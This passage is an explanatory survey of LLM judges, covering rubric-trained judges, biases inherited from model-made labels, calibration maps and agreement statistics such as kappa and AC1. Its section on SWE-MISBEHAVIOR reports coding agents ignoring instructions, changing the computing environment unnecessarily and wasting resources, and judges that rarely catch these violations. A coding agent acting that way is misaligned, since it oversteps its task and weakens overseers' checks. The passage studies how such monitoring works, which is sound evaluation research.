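RubriX chose the correct level 75.4% of the time on criteria it hadn't seen in training, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial model that picks among written options, and 49.8% for Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge without further training. RubriX could handle the test criteria without any training examples for them because it had learned from thousands of other criteria from the same sources, so the result doesn't show that 25 examples are enough to teach a judge a new criterion. About nine in ten of the test labels came from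 language models, since most of the test is from the Feedback Collection, a dataset generated with GPT-4.

RubriX did less well on eight sets of human labels with other styles of rubric. Jev was more accurate on six of them, by 1.7 to 14.1 percentage points, with the largest gap on a lawyers' checklist for legal answers. On BiGGen, where each prompt has its own rubric, RubriX's rankings of the answers had an average correlation of 0.434 with the human rankings. Qwen3-8B, the model from which the RubriX encoder was built, reached 0.527 when used as a judge without further training.

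RubriX's design may be partly responsible, because it never processes an answer and a level's description together, which makes it hard to check a specific fact that only the description mentions. Paramasivam and Rajkumar therefore recommend RubriX when developers can fine-tune it on rubrics like their own.

RubriX's speed advantage also depends on how long the rubric's level descriptions are. Once RubriX has stored the embeddings of the levels, a verdict takes about 28 milliseconds, whatever their length. The Qwen3-8B judge takes 516 milliseconds with five levels of 3,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), but only 32 with levels of 10 tokens. RubriX therefore saves little time on a checklist whose only levels are "met" and "not met".

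### Training a judge to accept any rubric

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to train a judge that works with any rubric a user supplies. The judge reads the task, the answer and the rubric, then writes an explanation and a score, which can be a level from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, or true or false. The training examples come from 45 datasets. Where a dataset had no rubric, Anugraha and colleagues used a template or had a language model write one.

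Most of these datasets had scores but no reasoning, so another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote it. Anugraha and colleagues kept an example only if DeepSeek-R1 reached the same score as the dataset, which left about 14,000 of 20,000 examples. A 14B version of R3 had 83.5% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. Its accuracy was 71.2% when trained without the reasoning and 76.3% when trained without the rubrics.

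Broad training didn't improve every kind of judgement. Full training raised Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench from 81.5% to 84.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether a summary is faithful to an article from 70.2% to 68.5%. The 4B and 8B versions lost more accuracy on the summary task. R3 can accept any rubric, but developers still have to check how well it applies theirs.

### What labels from a stronger model leave out

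Labels made by a model are attractive mainly because they are cheap. With seven criteria per prompt, the reinforcement learning stage for Meta's judge would have needed about 98,000 expert labels. Xie and colleagues got 18,032 labels from GPT-4o for about $12. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) likewise trained an 8B judge to reproduce the verdicts of a 32B model.

The new judge may learn the stronger model's mistakes, especially consistent ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this on a small model that sorts messages into categories, such as the department that should handle a request. They changed some of its 2,818 training labels to wrong ones. Changing 10% at random had no detectable effect, and changing 20% at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they changed 20% but always replaced a given label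 with the same easily confused alternative.

These were single runs on a different task, but they fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy while AI labels are biased. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but a model can learn consistent errors as if they were a real pattern.

Khan and Misri could measure the damage because they left the test labels alone. Xie and colleagues' test labels came from GPT-4o, like the training labels, so a judge that copies GPT-4o's mistakes gets credit for them. How much this can hide depends on how often GPT-4o agrees with people. If a judge matches GPT-4o on a share *a* of met/not-met labels, and GPT-4o matches people on a share *b*, the judge's human agreement *h* must satisfy

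$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; h \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

On PointRubric, *a* was 87.5% for the 1.7B probe. To estimate *b*, members of the research team marked 100 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with it on 90.9% of 600 criteria, after weighting. The probe's agreement with humans could therefore be anywhere from 78.4% to 96.6%. It would be 78.4% if the probe reproduced all of GPT-4o's mistakes and made its own errors on other criteria.

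The 90.9% is also a weighted average that counts strict requirements three times as much as softer qualities, such as completeness and clarity, where most of the disagreements occurred. If agreement on the strict requirements was 97%, for example, agreement on the rest would have been about 82%. The audit covered only PointRubric, so there is no comparable figure for the science questions.

PointRubric's answers were probably easier to mark than ordinary ones, too. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one answer meant to meet every criterion and one meant to be irrelevant. Xie and colleagues kept the question only if GPT-4o then gave the first answer full marks and the second at most 3 out of 10. These answers make up half of the dataset, and a judge can fail an irrelevant answer on most criteria without understanding the criteria. On the hard cases in *RubricEval*, GPT-4o scored only 55.97%,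 while random guessing between met and not met would score about 50%.

Using the same model to write and mark the answers may add a further bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or a related model. It didn't test judges trained on per-criterion labels, but a judge that learns from GPT-4o's verdicts could plausibly inherit such a preference.

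A stronger judge can even score lower on this kind of test. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 mark a sample of answers again, and its macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels was 0.853. The probe on the 8B model scored 0.864 on the science questions, but that doesn't mean it is a better judge than GPT-5. The samples may differ, and GPT-5 loses points whenever it corrects one of GPT-4o's errors.

Having a second model check the labels helps only partly. Paramasivam and Rajkumar kept a generated example only if an independent grader chose the intended level, and R3's filter works similarly. Such filters catch only mistakes that the two models don't share. They may also discard difficult cases on which reasonable graders would differ, which a judge needs in its training data.

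Labels made by a model are much safer to train on when the task leaves little room for judgement. *BERT-as-a-Judge* trained a 210-million-parameter encoder on about a million labels from one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, each marking whether an answer matched a known correct one. Eleven people checked 3,212 of these labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. On a broad multiple-choice test, the encoder matched Nemotron 98.5% of the time. If the checked labels are typical, the encoder must agree with people on at least 96% of the answers in that test.

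## How are a judge's scores brought onto the human scale?

Developers can bring a judge's scores closer to human ones without training the judge. They have people grade a calibration set, a sample of answers that the judge has also scored, and then fit a formula, or map, that estimates the human score from the judge's score. This also works with commercial models that outsiders can't train.

Many judges need some correction, but not always in the same direction. *MAM-AI* (2026), which presents a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared several judges with physicians on 6,853 criterion labels. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 percentage points lower. On another benchmark, *CalibratedRubric* (2026) found that judges were more lenient than people. The judges gave positive labels 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with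 47.1% for people.

### Four simple maps

Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same 100 answers from 1 to 5, and the judge gives each score to 20 answers. For each judge score, the table shows the average human score, followed by the corrected scores from four maps.

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
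| Shift | 1.60 | 2.60 | 3.60 | 4.60 | 5.60 |
| Straight line | 2.20 | 2.90 | 3.60 | 4.30 | 5.00 |
| Logistic curve | 2.04 | 2.91 | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.77 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The judge's average is 3.0 and the human average is 3.6, so the offset is −0.6 and the shift adds 0.6 to every score. A 5 then becomes 5.6, which is above the top of the scale. A shift also can't fix a disagreement that affects only one part of the scale. In *GANDR* (2026), which tests systems that answer legal questions, both human annotators gave a 5 to every answer that the judge rated 4, but agreement was high where the judge gave a 1 or a 5. Adding one point to every score would correct the 4s but make the 1s less accurate.

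A straight line has two adjustable numbers, an intercept *α* and a slope *β*:

$$g(j) = \alpha + \beta j$$

Here *j* is the judge's score and *g*(*j*) is the corrected score. In the example, the line that minimizes the squared error is *g*(*j*) = 1.5 + 0.7*j*, so an extra point from the judge goes with 0.7 extra points from people on average. A slope near zero means that the judge's score is almost no help in predicting the human score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) advises developers to investigate the judge's prompt if the slope is probably below about 0.3, because no correction will make such a judge useful.

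The logistic map, also known as Platt scaling, bends the line into an S-shaped curve that can't leave the scale:

$$g(j) = L + (U - L)\,\sigma(Aj + B)$$

*L* and *U* are the lowest and highest human scores, and the fit determines *A* and *B*. For met/not-met labels, *L* is 0 and *U* is 1, so the output is the probability that the criterion is met.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher judge score should never get a lower corrected score. It starts from the average human score at each judge score and merges neighbouring judge scores whose averages are in the wrong order. In the example, the judge's 2s have a higher human average than its 3s, so both become 3.25. On the calibration set, the corrected scores always have the same average as the human scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds answer length as a second input, because judges often favour long answers whatever their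 quality.

Because isotonic regression is so flexible, it can fit noise when each average comes from only a few answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that it overfitted when the scores took few distinct values, and that the logistic map was the most robust default.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, 2026) used isotonic regression to compare ten models on cases from a South African hospital. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored each model's work from 1 to 5 on four criteria: diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and safety. Their average score was about a point lower than that of expert panels. Bassett and colleagues used 330 panel evaluations to fit twelve maps from judge scores to the panels' scale, one for each combination of judge and criterion.

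The maps removed the offset, but the difference between the best and worst results shrank from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling, since a map that raises every score can't go above 5. Noise in the judge's scores is probably a second cause. A map of this kind predicts the average human score for each judge score, and when the judge is noisy, those averages lie closer together than the human scores.

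### What the maps leave unchanged

None of these maps can reverse the order of two answers, provided the slope is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, but if the judge gives the worse of two answers a higher score, the corrected scores will never rank the better one higher.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 ways of mapping a judge's scores onto the human scale, using five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after mapping, but the median absolute error fell from about 0.77 points to 0.55 with a straight line and 0.57 with isotonic regression.

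Their preferred map, quantile matching, reached 0.53. It finds what share of the judge's scores lie at or below a given score, then returns the human score with the same share at or below it:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}(F_J(j))$$

Quantile matching replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same quantile, using the cumulative distributions of the judge's scores (*F*ᴶ) and the human scores (*F*ᴴ). If 30% of the judge's scores are 2 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a judge's 2 becomes a 3. This keeps the spread of the human scores, which isotonic regression tends to compress. However, it ignores which human score belongs to which answer, so even a judge that scored at random would end up with a realistic distribution.

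Correction helped the smaller judges most. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came within 0.023 points of GPT-5's error on average, closing 84% of the original gap. This makes a cheap judge attractive when the size of the score matters, such as in tracking an average over time, but correction doesn't make the judge better at choosing between two answers.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

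When a judge gives probabilities, developers can check whether they match how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge marks 200 criteria as met with probability 0.9, and 150 of these verdicts (75%) are right. It marks another 100 as met with probability 0.6, and 60 are right. The judge is overconfident by 0.15 in the first group, while its probabilities match its accuracy in the second.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

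$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar z_b\right|$$

For group *b*, *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts, *p̄*ᵦ is their average probability and *z̄*ᵦ is the share that were right. *N* is the total number of verdicts. Here the ECE is (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10. A map that turns 0.9 into 0.75 would reduce it to zero. A judge that ignored the answers and always gave a probability of 0.7 would also have an ECE of zero, because people marked 210 of the 300 criteria as met.

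The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also depends on how well the probabilities separate the cases. It is the average squared distance between each probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2$$

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the criterion was met and 0 if it wasn't, and lower scores are better. The original judge scores 0.22, the corrected judge scores 0.205, and a constant prediction of 0.7 scores 0.21. The original judge does worse than the constant, and the corrected judge does only slightly better, because its two groups differ so little (75% met against 60%). Reporting a constant's Brier score next to the judge's makes this kind of weakness easy to see.

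### LLM-Rubric: one network for many graders

Hashemi and colleagues built LLM-Rubric, which, unlike a separate map for each criterion, combines the judge's scores on several criteria and distinguishes between individual human graders. They studied conversations in which a chatbot answers questions about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Their rubric had nine questions, covering qualities such as naturalness, citations, redundancy and conciseness. The last question was about the user's overall satisfaction, rated from 1 to 4.

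The judge, gpt-3.5-turbo, answered each question in a separate prompt. Instead of keeping only its answer, Hashemi and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to every option. A judge that is torn between 2 and 3 thus gives different information from one that is certain of a 3. All these probabilities form the input *x* of a small network with two hidden layers. Leaving out constant terms, its prediction for grader *a* on question *i* is

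$$z_1 = \sigma((W_1 + W_1^a)\,x), \qquad z_2 = \sigma((W_2 + W_2^a)\,z_1), \qquad \hat p_a = \text{softmax}((V_i + V_i^a)\,z_2)$$

All graders share the weights *W*₁, *W*₂ and *V*ᵢ, while the weights marked *a* are specific to each grader. These can lower every prediction for a strict grader, or make citations count more for a grader who cares about them. The output is a probability for each possible score, and the final prediction is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for the scores 1 to 4 give 2.9.

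The training data consisted of 250 synthetic conversations in which a language model played the user. Three graders from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings passed quality checks, about 31 per grader. The network first learned to predict the answers to all nine questions, then continued training on overall satisfaction alone. For the test, 13 of the same graders had a total of 223 real conversations with the chatbots and rated their own.

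The table shows how well several methods predicted satisfaction in the real conversations. The error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human score.

| Prediction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own satisfaction score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Average score from training, every time | 0.82 | none |
| Network given only the satisfaction question | 0.784 | 0.211 |
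| LLM-Rubric, all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Oracle, also given the grader's other eight answers | 0.289 | 0.717 |

The uncorrected judge did worse than always predicting the same score. Correcting its satisfaction score alone did only slightly better than that constant prediction, and most of the improvement came from adding the other eight questions.

The size of that improvement is hard to interpret. Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the error that LLM-Rubric explains about three quarters of the variation in human scores. But predictions with a correlation of 0.35 can explain at most 12% of the variation (0.35²), which would leave an error above 0.7. The two figures can't both describe the same pooled predictions. If the correlation was calculated separately for each grader and then averaged, the low error could come mainly from learning which graders are generous and which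 are strict. However, the network that saw only the satisfaction question also had personal weights, and its error was still 0.784. A baseline that always predicted each grader's average would help settle this, but the published results don't include one. The increase in correlation from 0.143 to 0.350 is probably the safer measure of progress.

Hashemi and colleagues also trained the network to predict the other questions, and it improved on the judge for all of them. Four examples:

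| Question | Judge: error | Judge: correlation | LLM-Rubric: error | LLM-Rubric: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do claims have citations? | 0.796 | 0.347 | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Do the citations support the claims? | 0.919 | 0.166 | 0.706 | 0.494 |
| Are the replies concise? | 1.240 | 0.057 | 0.693 | 0.318 |
| Are the replies free of redundancy? | 1.726 | 0.030 | 0.430 | 0.279 |

On redundancy, people mostly gave high scores with little spread, so much of the judge's huge error was probably an offset that a constant shift could have removed. But the judge's redundancy scores were also barely correlated with the human ones, so the network must have predicted redundancy largely from the answers to other questions. That is fine for estimating a grader's score but risky for diagnosing a model, since the predicted score may contain little information about redundancy itself.

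Hashemi and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the personal weights raised the error from 0.422 to 0.601 and lowered the correlation to 0.198, a larger effect than skipping either the first stage of training (0.525 and 0.226) or the second (0.493 and 0.249). Removing the question about redundancy made almost no difference, but removing the one about the presence of citations cut the correlation to 0.075. That is lower than the judge's correlation on its own, which suggests that a network trained on so little data may be unstable.

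The oracle in the first table shows how much better the predictions could be if the judge answered each question as the grader did. Its correlation of 0.717 is twice LLM-Rubric's, so the main weakness was the judge's answers rather than how the network combined them. Personal weights also mattered less when the answers were accurate, since the oracle still reached 0.582 without them.

LLM-Rubric's probabilities were well calibrated, at least on the synthetic conversations. A smoothed version of ECE, which doesn't depend on how the verdicts are grouped, was below 0.05 for each of the four scores. Weak predictions can also be well calibrated, as with the constant judge.

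gpt-3.5-turbo is very old by now, and a current judge would probably answer the individual questions much better. It could still leave work for a correction layer. GPT-5 was far stricter than the physicians in *MAM-AI*, and no judge can know which grader's taste to follow unless someone supplies that information. Newer models may also be poor at weighing criteria. *JudgeProfile* (2026) selected six attributes that best predicted people's choices and used them in two ways, either as a written rubric for the judge or as separate scores with fitted weights. The fitted weights did better by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points on two Qwen3.5 models and Llama 4 Scout. That is a modest gain, and it doesn't show how much the largest models would benefit.

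### RULERS: a fixed checklist before the map

Mapping a judge's scores onto the human scale can correct them only if the judge reads the rubric the same way each time. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) address both inconsistent readings and the difference in scale with a system called RULERS, which also doesn't train the judge.

A language model first turns the human rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, grouped into traits such as organization and use of evidence. RULERS then locks the checklist, so the judge scores every text on the same items in the same wording.

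Next, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and quotes passages from the text as evidence. A program checks that the quotations appear where the judge located them. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the mark. The marks for each trait are then combined into a trait score. For example, five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 earn 6 of 10 points, which converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

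Finally, a regression fitted on 200 human-scored texts combines the trait scores, and quantile matching moves the result onto the human scale.

To test whether this last stage could explain the whole gain, Hong and colleagues applied it to an ordinary judge that gives one overall score. The table shows agreement with people when GPT-4o mini is the judge, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

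| Task | Ordinary judge | Ordinary judge, corrected | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Correction alone helped on every task, but on both kinds of essay it produced only about a third of RULERS's gain. On summaries, RULERS's advantage is small compared with the uncertainty, and another checklist method did better than RULERS with Llama 3.1 judges.

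It is less clear which part of RULERS accounts for the gain. Removing the locked checklist, the evidence or the quantile matching lowered the average on all four tasks, but most of the drops were small relative to the margins of error. On argumentative essays, the version without evidence still scored 0.683. The comparison with the ordinary judge is also uneven, because the regression used several trait scores from RULERS but only one overall score from the ordinary judge. Much of the gain may therefore come from combining several scores, as in LLM-Rubric.

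### New graders, prompts and models

Every map depends on later answers being similar to the calibration set, and on the judge and graders staying the same. If a company replaces the model behind its judge, the old map may correct an offset that no longer exists. LLM-Rubric's test provides little evidence about such changes, since it used the same judge, the same topic and graders who had already rated the training data.

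The network has no data for learning a new grader's weights. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) instead uses the user's past scores, either shifting the judge's scores to match the user's past average or matching their whole distribution. Neither method needs the judge to have scored the old conversations, but both assume that the new conversations are about as good as the old ones. If a chatbot improves and a user's real average rises from 3 to 4, the shift will move the judge's average back to 3 and hide the improvement.

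Scores from rubrics written for a single prompt are even harder to map. Few other prompts would use the criteria in the hiking rubric, for example, so researchers cannot collect enough labels to fit a map for each criterion. Pooling labels across criteria instead can correct a judge that is strict in general, but not one that is strict about headers and lenient about durations. Subasic and colleagues included one dataset of this kind, BiGGen Bench, and none of their maps reduced its error to the level typical of the other datasets.

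The calibration set also has to be large enough. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), when there were fewer than about 40 human-scored items, the results of a linear rescaling were too uncertain to distinguish from no correlation with human scores. Developers who only want to correct a pass rate over many answers don't need to rescale individual scores. They can estimate how often the judge wrongly passes or fails a criterion and adjust the pass rate accordingly.

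## What do the agreement statistics measure?

To estimate how often a judge wrongly passes or fails a criterion, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels and count the answers in four groups: both the human and the judge mark the criterion as met (*a*), only the human does (*b*), only the judge does (*c*), or neither does (*d*). All the agreement statistics for met/not-met labels summarize these four counts, but they can give opposite impressions of the same judge.

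### Two criteria with 90% agreement

Suppose human graders and an LLM judge mark 100 answers on two criteria, "cites a source" and "avoids insulting the user". The human graders mark 50 answers as citing a source and 94 as avoiding insults.

| Human label | Judge's verdict | Cites a source | Avoids insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met (*a*) | 45 | 89 |
| Met | Not met (*b*) | 5 | 5 |
| Not met | Met (*c*) | 5 | 5 |
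| Not met | Not met (*d*) | 45 | 1 |

Raw agreement is the share of matching marks, (*a* + *d*)/100, which is 0.90 for both criteria. However, the judge catches 45 of the 50 answers without a source and only one of the six insulting answers. Sensitivity and specificity separate the two kinds of error:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{d}{c+d}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for met and not met:

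$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

Cohen's kappa compares the raw agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement to expect if the judge handed out the same number of passes and fails at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_H\, p_J + (1-p_H)(1-p_J)$$

Here *p*ᴴ and *p*ᴶ are the shares of answers that the human and the judge mark as met. For sources, *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. For insults, *p*ₑ is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. The judge's agreement with the human is only 1.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is 0.11.

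Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e'}{1 - p_e'}, \qquad p_e' = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here *π* is the average of *p*ᴴ and *p*ᴶ. For insults, the chance term is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, and AC1 is 0.89.

| Statistic | What it measures | Cites a source | Avoids insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often the marks match | 0.90 | 0.90 |
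| Sensitivity | Share of met criteria that the judge passes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | Share of unmet criteria that the judge fails | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | How well the judge detects each label, with equal weight | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | The same, but also counting false alarms for each label | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | Improvement over random marks in the same proportions | 0.80 | 0.11 |
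| Gwet's AC1 | Improvement over a chance level of at most 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

### Why kappa and AC1 disagree

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 as one label becomes more common, while AC1's falls towards 0. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* explains Gwet's objection that chance agreement with two labels should never exceed 0.5. The idea is that graders guess only on hard cases, so little of their agreement on easy cases is luck.

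This is a reasonable view of two careful people but a risky one of an untested judge. If the judge passed all 100 answers on the insult criterion, its AC1 would rise from 0.89 to 0.94, even though it would catch no insults. Its kappa would fall to 0 and its balanced accuracy to 0.50. AC1 is useful for estimating how often two graders will give the same mark on a similar mix of answers, but a high value doesn't show that a judge can detect the rare label.

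AC1 suits the study in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), which needed pairs of answers that people consider about equally good. Two annotators checked 100 candidate pairs and agreed on 96, giving an AC1 of 0.958. They both preferred the same, slightly more specific answer in only one pair. If the other 95 matching labels were all ties, kappa would have been about 0.3. The high AC1 supports the claim that most pairs were close, but it wouldn't support a claim that the annotators can identify the exceptions.

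Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of labels as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on a criterion that people mark as met 94% of the time. Its kappa is 0.47, compared with 0.80 when half the labels are "met", although its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. Macro-F1 also falls, from 0.90 to 0.73, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.90. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows, using calculations for two graders with equal error rates, that this effect becomes evident once one label makes up more than about 60% of cases.

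A low kappa can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that one label is rare, or both. Sensitivity and specificity help to distinguish these causes. On the insult criterion, the specificity of 0.17 suggests that the judge is poor, but there were only six insulting answers, of which the judge labeled one correctly. The 95% confidence interval extends from below 0.01 to 0.64, so developers need more insulting answers before they can say much about this judge.

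Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure for choosing a judge to compare models. The reason follows from the pass rate that a judge reports when a share *π* of answers truly meets the criterion:

$$\text{reported rate} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + \pi\, J, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

*J* is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1)/2. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, the measured difference in their pass rates is *J* times the true difference. Suppose the true pass rates are 80% and 60%. With the error rates from the source criterion, *J* is 0.80 and the measured rates are 74% and 58%. With those from the insult criterion, *J* is 0.11 and the measured rates are 92% and 90%.

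Many papers describe kappas with bands that Landis and Koch proposed, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The bands also don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. One pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the bands would label the same agreement "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

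Agreement between two people on the same items is a more informative reference. On *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge had "substantial" kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 with two reviewers. However, it disagreed with each reviewer about twice as often as they disagreed with each other.

### Rare violations in coding agents

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered the prevalence problem in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* when they tested judges of coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands). Three people labelled 200 agent runs for four kinds of misbehaviour, and the majority decided each label. The table gives each judge's raw agreement with these labels, followed by its kappa.

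| Misbehaviour | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 |
| Failing to follow the instructions | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 |
| Changing the computing environment unnecessarily | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| Wasting computing resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 |

A negative kappa means that the judge agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas in the last two rows to the rarity of violations. When violations are rare, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to bring observed agreement below it.

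The explanation is correct, but the judges still performed poorly. If the raw agreement and the kappas come from the same 200 runs, the environment figures fit only one set of counts, in which people found one violation and all three judges missed it. Claude flagged three other runs, Gemini flagged 14, and a third judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged 51. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people on 99.5% of runs, more than any of the three.

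One real violation is far too few to estimate how often these judges detect violations. The labels are more useful for estimating how often they raise false alarms. Gemini, which Do and colleagues chose as their main judge, wrongly flagged about 7% of runs. This matters because many of the environment violation rates they report for agents are below 10%.

The rarity of the misbehaviour can't explain the difference between the two judges on file reading, because both were compared with the same human labels. Gemini's kappa of 0.85 and Claude's of 0.08 reflect a real difference in how well they detected this misbehaviour. The difference looks much smaller in raw agreement, which was 96.5% for Gemini and 85.0% for Claude.

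Developers can test a judge on rare violations by collecting more runs that are likely to contain them, then reporting sensitivity and specificity. Kappa and raw agreement on such a sample would reflect its artificial mix of labels rather than the mix in actual use.

### Judges that are too strict

A judge can detect nearly every violation and still be wrong most of the time when it reports one. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had experts in machine learning mark research plans against rubrics, with three experts for each of 100 research goals. They then compared the experts' majority votes with the verdicts of three judges. These are the results for plans by the model they had trained:

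| Judge | Met criteria that it passed | Unmet criteria that it failed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.3% | 95.0% | 39.7% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 96.2% | 44.0% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 89.2% | 52.6% | 0.17 |

On plans by the untrained model, the judges passed 22% to 49% of the met criteria and failed 91% to 98% of the unmet ones.

The figures in the table imply that the experts marked about 84% of criteria as met. Out of 100 criteria, GPT-5 would therefore pass about 25 of the 84 marked as met and fail 15 of the 16 marked as not met. The experts would agree with about 25 of its 26 passes but only 15 of its 74 fails, or about 20%. A pass from GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence that the experts would pass the criterion too, but a fail is weak evidence that they would fail it.

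A judge that passed everything would provide no information about the plans, yet it would reach 84% raw agreement here, more than twice GPT-5's, and a developer who looked only at that statistic would choose it. Balanced accuracy ranks GPT-5 higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.50.

Judges and experts may disagree partly because they apply different standards. In Goel and colleagues' grading method, a judge passes a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan follows seven general guidelines, which include giving specific details and avoiding needless cost. The experts generally passed a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. None of these statistics can show whether a judge misread a plan or applied a stricter rule, so someone has to read the reasons behind a sample of the disagreements to find out.

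### Why pooling criteria misleads

Combining the labels for several criteria can make a judge look accurate even if it never reads the answers. Suppose people mark 50 answers on two criteria and find that 45 use complete sentences and five include a diagram. A judge marks every answer "met" for complete sentences and "not met" for diagrams.

| Human label | Judge's verdict | Complete sentences | Diagram | Pooled |
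|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Met | Not met | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Not met | Met | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Not met | Not met | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| **Kappa** | | **0** | **0** | **0.80** |

The pooled counts are identical to those for "cites a source" in the first example, so every statistic computed from them is the same. Pooled balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are both 0.90. Within each criterion, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0, and balanced accuracy is 0.50. The judge's labels reflect which criterion is usually met, but not which answers meet it. AC1 is 0.89 even within a criterion, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

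This judge gives every answer the same marks, so a developer can't use it to find out which of two answers is better. A report therefore has to give agreement separately for each criterion, along with how many labels of each kind people gave.

In practice, a judge's agreement with human graders often varies widely between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark chemistry answers against met/not-met criteria, and about 81% of its verdicts matched the human labels. For a question about finding the errors in another student's answer, kappa was above 0.76 on six of the seven criteria. Kappa was near zero on several criteria that people almost always marked as met, including one where a judge could be right 93% of the time by always saying "met". On a criterion for partly correct explanations, kappa was −0.385 because the judge tended to give credit where the human grader hadn't.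 The overall accuracy doesn't show that this criterion needs rewriting.

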